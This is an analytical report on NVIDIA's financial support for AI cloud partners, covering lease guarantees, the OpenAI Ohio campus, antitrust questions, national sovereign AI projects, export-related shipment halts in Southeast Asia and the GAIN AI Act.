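The headline is misleading, because The Information's total also covers other large customers. NVIDIA's biggest guarantee is for a campus in Ohio where OpenAI will be the tenant. This guarantee is capped at $105 billion, according to Kress's comments in Jon Peddie Research's *nvidia financial results for q226 fy27*. NVIDIA's guarantees on the leases of its AI cloud partners came to at most $3.5 billion in July. If The Information's total includes the Ohio guarantee, as the mention of other large customers suggests, that guarantee accounts for more than 60% of the total.

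By the end of the next quarter, NVIDIA's maximum exposure under its guarantees had grown to $118 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). That total still included up to $105 billion for OpenAI, which leaves about $13 billion for other partners, nearly four times the July figure. NVIDIA had not yet paid anything under the guarantees. The Ohio guarantee takes effect in phases, with the first expected in NVIDIA's 2029 fiscal year, which begins in early 2028.

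Guarantees are separate from NVIDIA's offtake. Tunguz reports that NVIDIA had $102 billion in commitments for cloud services and data-center leases in October, of which $32 billion was directly with neoclouds. Together with the $13 billion in guarantees and the $7 billion in investments, that makes roughly $52 billion for neoclouds, assuming that the amounts don't overlap and that all the smaller guarantees are for neoclouds. This is less than a third of the headline figure. NVIDIA's $390 billion in supply commitments doesn't belong in the total, because NVIDIA owes that money to its own suppliers.

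NVIDIA's shareholdings follow the same pattern. NVIDIA (2026), its report for the July quarter, lists $42.8 billion in marketable equity and $51.2 billion in securities that don't trade publicly, up from a combined $35 billion in January. But Kress said NVIDIA had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier AI labs, about seven times what The Information counted for AI clouds.

NVIDIA's money thus goes mainly to large buyers that aren't hyperscalers, and only partly to small clouds. Avoiding rival chip designers doesn't fully explain this, since OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was designing its own chip with Broadcom. NVIDIA's guarantee for the Ohio campus addresses the threat of rival chips by allowing only NVIDIA systems on the site, with limited exceptions.

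NVIDIA also helps some financially strong customers by giving them more time to pay. In the July quarter, it took an average of 60 days to collect payment, up from 45. Tunguz attributes the increase to non-hyperscale buyers that need financing, but Kress attributed it to longer payment terms for certain investment-grade customers making large purchases. Hyperscalers are more likely than most neoclouds to be investment-grade, so at least some of the easier terms probably went to the largest buyers.

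Neoclouds may now find it harder to get NVIDIA's support. Huang had left by the time NVIDIA reported its October-quarter results, and Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) names Kress as interim chief executive. Tunguz quotes her telling analysts that NVIDIA would be "disciplined & selective" in its support. She also told them that NVIDIA wanted operators to bring their own capital and buildings with power. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that she called this a clarification of existing terms, not a change of policy.

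Tunguz argues that stricter financing will return bargaining power to the hyperscalers. He links this to the October dip in the neoclouds' share, but Kress made these comments after the quarter had ended, so any effect should appear in later results.

### Small renters are not the same as small clouds

*The Wall Street Journal*'s August 2026 report on approved renters also said that NVIDIA had paused some deals under the AI Compute Partnership within two months of introducing it. The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026) summarizes the report, which relied on people familiar with the matter. Besides approving renters, NVIDIA wanted clouds to spread capacity among several smaller AI companies instead of one large buyer. Some clouds objected that they should be free to choose their own customers. Some NVIDIA employees worried about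 how much control the company was taking and whether it would attract antitrust scrutiny.

NVIDIA's denial was loosely worded. A spokesperson said the new business model "is still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand", but Tom's Hardware noted that the newspaper hadn't claimed NVIDIA had abandoned the program. Both accounts could be true if the program remains in place while some of its deals are on hold.

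NVIDIA reportedly prefers that clouds rent to small customers, which can be bad for a small cloud. A small cloud may find it easiest to get a loan by renting a whole site to one large company, since lenders like a single, financially strong customer. Under the reported terms, NVIDIA would rather the cloud find 20 startups, which takes more sales staff, more support and more work to keep customers separate. A large cloud that already serves hundreds of startups could easily meet the same condition.

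NVIDIA has reason to want this because the program makes the most difference where the renters are small. A site with one large, creditworthy tenant can often get a loan without NVIDIA's help. Startups that build their products on NVIDIA's software may also keep using its chips as they grow, whereas a large AI lab can design its own or negotiate with several suppliers.

### Competition inquiries and lawful reasons

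Regulators were asking how NVIDIA allocates GPUs well before the AI Compute Partnership existed. French investigators searched its offices in September 2023, according to press reports. In June 2024 the French competition authority expressed concern about NVIDIA's investments in AI clouds such as CoreWeave. NVIDIA disclosed in its annual report for fiscal 2024 that regulators in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China had requested information about its GPU sales and its efforts to allocate supply.

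In 2024, press reports said the US Justice Department was investigating whether NVIDIA made it harder for customers to switch suppliers or penalized those who also bought rivals' chips. NVIDIA denied receiving a subpoena. These disclosures and reports are at least about two years old, so they don't show where the US, EU or French inquiries stand in late 2026.

LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported in August that the newer financing could expose NVIDIA to a lawsuit over anticompetitive practices. The possibility of a lawsuit is not evidence that NVIDIA has broken the law.

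NVIDIA has ordinary business reasons for most of what it does. Any supplier that depends on a handful of buyers would want more of them. Supporting neoclouds' borrowing also creates customers that couldn't otherwise afford the hardware. Even NVIDIA's approval of renters is plausibly justified, because NVIDIA has to pay if the capacity goes unsold and export rules require its sellers to know who will use the chips.

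US law generally lets a company choose its customers, and helping small buyers compete with large ones can increase competition. The legal risk is greater when a dominant supplier uses scarce products or financing to keep customers away from its rivals. EU law also places special duties on dominant companies. The Ohio campus raises a more direct legal question than the support for Sharon AI or Firmus, because its terms largely exclude other chipmakers' systems throughout its 20-year leases. NVIDIA could answer that it is guaranteeing the leases, and that a site full of its own hardware is easier to pass on to another customer if OpenAI can't pay. Kress made a similar point in August, saying NVIDIA's risk was limited because its systems could be redeployed to other customers.

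## What part do NVIDIA's cloud partners play in national AI projects?

NVIDIA's cloud partners build and run many of the data centers that governments describe as sovereign AI, meaning AI computing that a country wants located, operated or governed within its own jurisdiction. The partner usually provides the site, power, staff and customers, while NVIDIA provides the chips and much of the software. This can give a country control over its data and over who uses the machines, but the country still depends on NVIDIA, an American company, and sometimes on the US government, to get more machines.

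### What governments want and what NVIDIA offers

Governments use the word "sovereign" for several goals, and a project can meet one without meeting the others. Some governments want the machines in their own country. Others also want an operator that foreign courts can't compel, which is harder. Under the CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American cloud company controls even if the company stores it abroad. An ordinary Amazon data center in Frankfurt therefore keeps data in Germany but still leaves it subject to US law. Governments may also want to decide which hospitals, universities or startups get computing time, or to train local engineers to run a large cluster.

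NVIDIA defined sovereign AI in 2024 as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. On its current page for cloud partners, NVIDIA emphasizes skills and wider use of AI to meet local needs. A data center that uses only NVIDIA hardware can meet the definition, because it doesn't require a country to have a choice of chip suppliers.

On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress explained the preference for regional partners by arguing that a government can give land and power directly to a local cloud but would never do so for a foreign hyperscaler. She added that NVIDIA doesn't compete with these partners because it doesn't own a cloud. That is only partly reassuring, since NVIDIA rents capacity from some of them for its own DGX Cloud service.

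Kress said that most of NVIDIA's sovereign business goes through regional neoclouds. NVIDIA also contributes to national AI projects in other ways. In July 2026, it announced that it would build an AI data center with Noetra, Japan's national AI company, and it also supplies public supercomputers.

### How much sovereign AI is worth to NVIDIA

NVIDIA put its sovereign AI revenue at more than $30 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. That was about 15% of the $194 billion in data-center revenue it reported on its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). It has since given growth rates instead of dollar amounts. Sovereign revenue rose by more than 80% year over year in the April 2026 quarter, according to its *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). In the July quarter, it more than tripled year over year and was 35% higher than in the April quarter.

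These rates are consistent only if sales were very uneven a year earlier. If sovereign revenue was 100 in the April 2025 quarter, growth of just over 80% takes it to about 180 in April 2026, and another 35% takes it to about 243 in July. If 243 is more than triple the July 2025 figure, that figure was below 81, so revenue must have fallen by about a fifth between April and July 2025. Either a few large national orders move the total, or NVIDIA changed what it counts as sovereign.

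NVIDIA hasn't published a rule for which sales it counts as sovereign. In February 2026, Kress attributed the year's growth mainly to customers based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. If NVIDIA classifies sales by the customer's headquarters, purchases by Amsterdam-based Nebius could count as sovereign even when Nebius installs the chips in the United States. Total sovereign sales are therefore a poor measure of how much computing power governments control.

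### Four national projects

In Paris in June 2025, NVIDIA announced a series of European projects, many led by telecom companies. ABI Research's *NVIDIA GTC in Paris Brings a Boost to the Burgeoning European Neocloud* lists Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud in Germany, an expansion of Telenor's sovereign cloud in Norway, and Nscale's government-supported plan for 10,000 GPUs in the United Kingdom. The French telecom company Orange joined NVIDIA's cloud partner program at the same time.

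In Germany, NVIDIA and Deutsche Telekom planned 10,000 GPUs for manufacturers and other industrial users, and in November 2025 they valued the project at about €1 billion. Telekom opened it in Munich's Tucherpark district in February 2026 with nearly 10,000 GPUs. The building belongs to Polarise, a German AI provider, which lists the data center among its own and names a large European telecom company as a partner (Polarise, 2026). The data center went from concept to operation in six months, partly because Polarise converts existing buildings that already have permits and grid connections.

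In Malaysia, the YTL group owns both the site and the cloud. Its utility company, YTL Power, announced in December 2023 that it would work with NVIDIA on AI infrastructure worth 20 billion ringgit, then about $4.3 billion, at its data center campus in Johor. YTL later promised a system built from GB200 racks with more than 300 exaflops of AI computing power (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second). Each rack has a peak speed of 0.72 or 1.44 exaflops, depending on the precision of the calculation, so the system would need roughly 15,000 to 30,000 GPUs. NVIDIA confirms that YTL is a cloud partner but doesn't say how many GPUs YTL has installed.

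Yotta, which belongs to India's Hiranandani property group, announced in 2023 that it would have 16,384 H100s by mid-2024 and 32,768 GPUs by the end of 2025. In January 2025, it offered 8,192 H100s to the IndiaAI Mission, a government program that subsidizes computing for local researchers and startups. This was half of the 2024 target, although Yotta may have kept other GPUs for private customers. In February 2026, Yotta announced a $2 billion cluster of 20,736 newer GPUs, due to start operating that August. NVIDIA agreed to rent part of it for four years in a deal worth more than $1 billion.

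Saudi Arabia's project is the closest of the four to direct state ownership. Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, announced in May 2025 that it would buy several hundred thousand NVIDIA GPUs over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. Humain needed US approval to import them, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, enough for the first phase but far short of the full plan.

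| | Munich, Germany | Johor, Malaysia | Yotta, India | Humain, Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site owner | Polarise | YTL | Yotta, for its main campuses | Humain and its partners |
| Operator | Deutsche Telekom | YTL | Yotta | Humain |
| Main funding | Private companies | YTL | Yotta, with rent from NVIDIA and public subsidies for users | Sovereign wealth fund and partners |
| GPUs promised | 10,000 | Roughly 15,000 to 30,000, estimated from promised speed | 20,736 in the 2026 cluster | 18,000 at first, then several hundred thousand |
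| GPUs running in late 2026 | Nearly 10,000, as of February | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | No reliable figure |
| Confirmed cloud partner | Unclear for both companies | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

Partner status is a poor guide to whether the company behind a national AI project is state-owned. YTL and Yotta, both confirmed partners, are private companies. State-owned Humain doesn't appear in NVIDIA's 2026 overview of its AI clouds, and neither does Deutsche Telekom. The overview isn't a complete list, so both could still be partners.

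### The halt in shipments to Southeast Asia

Citing three people familiar with the matter, the *Financial Times* reported on November 26, 2026, that NVIDIA had told server makers to stop shipping machines with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro then told buyers in those countries that NVIDIA wouldn't allow their orders to leave, according to *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), a Reuters account in The Straits Times. Reuters didn't independently confirm the story, and NVIDIA, Dell and Supermicro didn't immediately respond to it.

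The US license requirement for the same four countries and Brazil had taken effect a week earlier. It was unclear whether the halt would end once NVIDIA and the server makers had worked out how to comply. Faisal describes it as a pause to give them time to do so, which is plausible but more definite than the Reuters account.

The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries* reports that cloud providers have 90 days to obtain licenses. This grace period applies to data centers already serving Chinese companies and doesn't allow blocked shipments to proceed.

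During the halt, YTL can keep serving customers in Malaysia with the machines already installed, but it can't add new NVIDIA servers. Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecom company that NVIDIA lists among its AI cloud partners, is in the same position, and Firmus's planned campus in Batam also depends on shipments to Indonesia. A delay can be expensive for a cloud company that has borrowed to build a data center, because it owes interest whether or not the servers arrive.

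The license rule exempts American companies, which also gives them an advantage over local clouds such as YTL. A policy meant to keep chips away from China could therefore make an American cloud the quicker option for a country that wanted a local one. The halt reported in November seems broader than the rule, since the Reuters account mentions no exception for American buyers.

The US government had particular reason to be suspicious of the region's cloud companies. US officials have been looking into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and NVIDIA partner, illegally diverted advanced chips to China.

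### Does local operation make a project sovereign?

Critics argue that these projects deepen dependence on a single American supplier. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, distinguishes between the country where a data center is located, the nationality of the cloud company that runs it and the nationality of its chip supplier. The projects in Munich, Johor, India and Saudi Arabia all have local sites and operators, but their chips come from NVIDIA.

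Switching suppliers is difficult because developers write much of their AI code for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and moving it to another company's chips can take months of rewriting and testing. ABI Research described NVIDIA as having a de facto monopoly in 2025, with few customers adopting AMD or Intel GPUs. It expected DGX Cloud Lepton, NVIDIA's platform for finding and managing GPUs across many clouds, to tie developers even more closely to NVIDIA's hardware and software. A country that owns its data center could therefore still find it impractical to replace NVIDIA's GPUs with another make.

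The projects differ more in their finances. Humain relies on Saudi state money, and the Munich project on private European and American companies. Yotta depends partly on NVIDIA, which has promised rent worth more than half the announced cost of the new cluster. The rent makes the project easier to finance, but part of the Indian cluster will serve NVIDIA's needs first. Because Yotta is selling capacity to NVIDIA, it should also have to meet NVIDIA's *Requirements for AI Clouds*.

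Of the things a national AI project depends on, US permission is the one a country can do least about. Humain needed approval before its first large delivery, and Malaysian buyers went from not needing a license to needing one within days. Germany and India aren't among the five countries in the November rule, but they could be added. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries, including India but not Germany. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, just before companies had to comply.

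Supporters reply that most users don't need control over chips. A German manufacturer may care mainly about whether a foreign government can demand its designs. A local cloud has an advantage here because NVIDIA sells the GPUs but doesn't hold the customer's files. Polarise makes a similar argument, promising companies AI tools that let them keep control of their data. It also says that a European entity will eventually own and operate every layer of its service, though this is true only of the machines, not the technology inside them.

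Local operators can also give better access and support to customers that a hyperscaler might neglect. Faye (2026), in *Sovereign AI factory in Germany wins startups with no lock-in*, reports that HammerHAI, a public project in Stuttgart, aims to attract startups and small companies by offering human support and the freedom to leave. Engineers who learn to run such a cluster can use most of their skills on a cluster with different chips. Knowledge of cooling, storage, security and scheduling transfers more easily than code written for CUDA.

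The supporters' argument is strongest for data and machines that a country already has. A GPU can run for years after a shipment ban, which gives a government time to look for alternatives, but the country's computing power will fall behind as newer chips come out elsewhere. NVIDIA also keeps some oversight of local operators. Its reported tracking requirement for Southeast Asia may mean that a national cloud there has to tell a foreign supplier where its machines are.

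A government can reduce these risks by keeping spare parts, writing software that runs on several makes of chip and buying some capacity from another supplier. All of these measures cost money. Using a second American supplier, such as AMD, would reduce dependence on NVIDIA but not on US export policy.

### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would have required sellers of advanced AI chips to certify before exporting them that US customers had been offered the chips first and that the export wouldn't delay American orders. Early descriptions referred to foreign buyers in general, but the version the Senate passed in October 2025, as part of its annual defense bill, was aimed at China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Under that version, Deutsche Telekom, YTL, Yotta and Humain probably wouldn't have had to wait behind American buyers.

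Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, led the effort, and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren backed it. Microsoft supported the bill publicly, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon supported it too. Both buy NVIDIA's chips in large numbers, and the bill would have made it easier for trusted American companies to ship chips to their own data centers abroad. The AI company Anthropic also supported it.

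NVIDIA opposed the bill. The company said that it never deprives American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the law would restrict competition to solve a problem that didn't exist. White House officials also urged Congress to reject the bill. Huang met President Trump and Republican senators in Washington in early December 2025. The final defense bill, which Trump signed later that month, left out the provision.

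NVIDIA's claim that there was no problem is hard to check without seeing its order queue, and harder to defend during a long shortage. In August 2026, Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028. While it does, sending chips to one country means a buyer in another has to wait. A broader law that put American buyers first everywhere would make national projects from Munich to Johor wait behind them as a matter of US policy, with no say in the decision.
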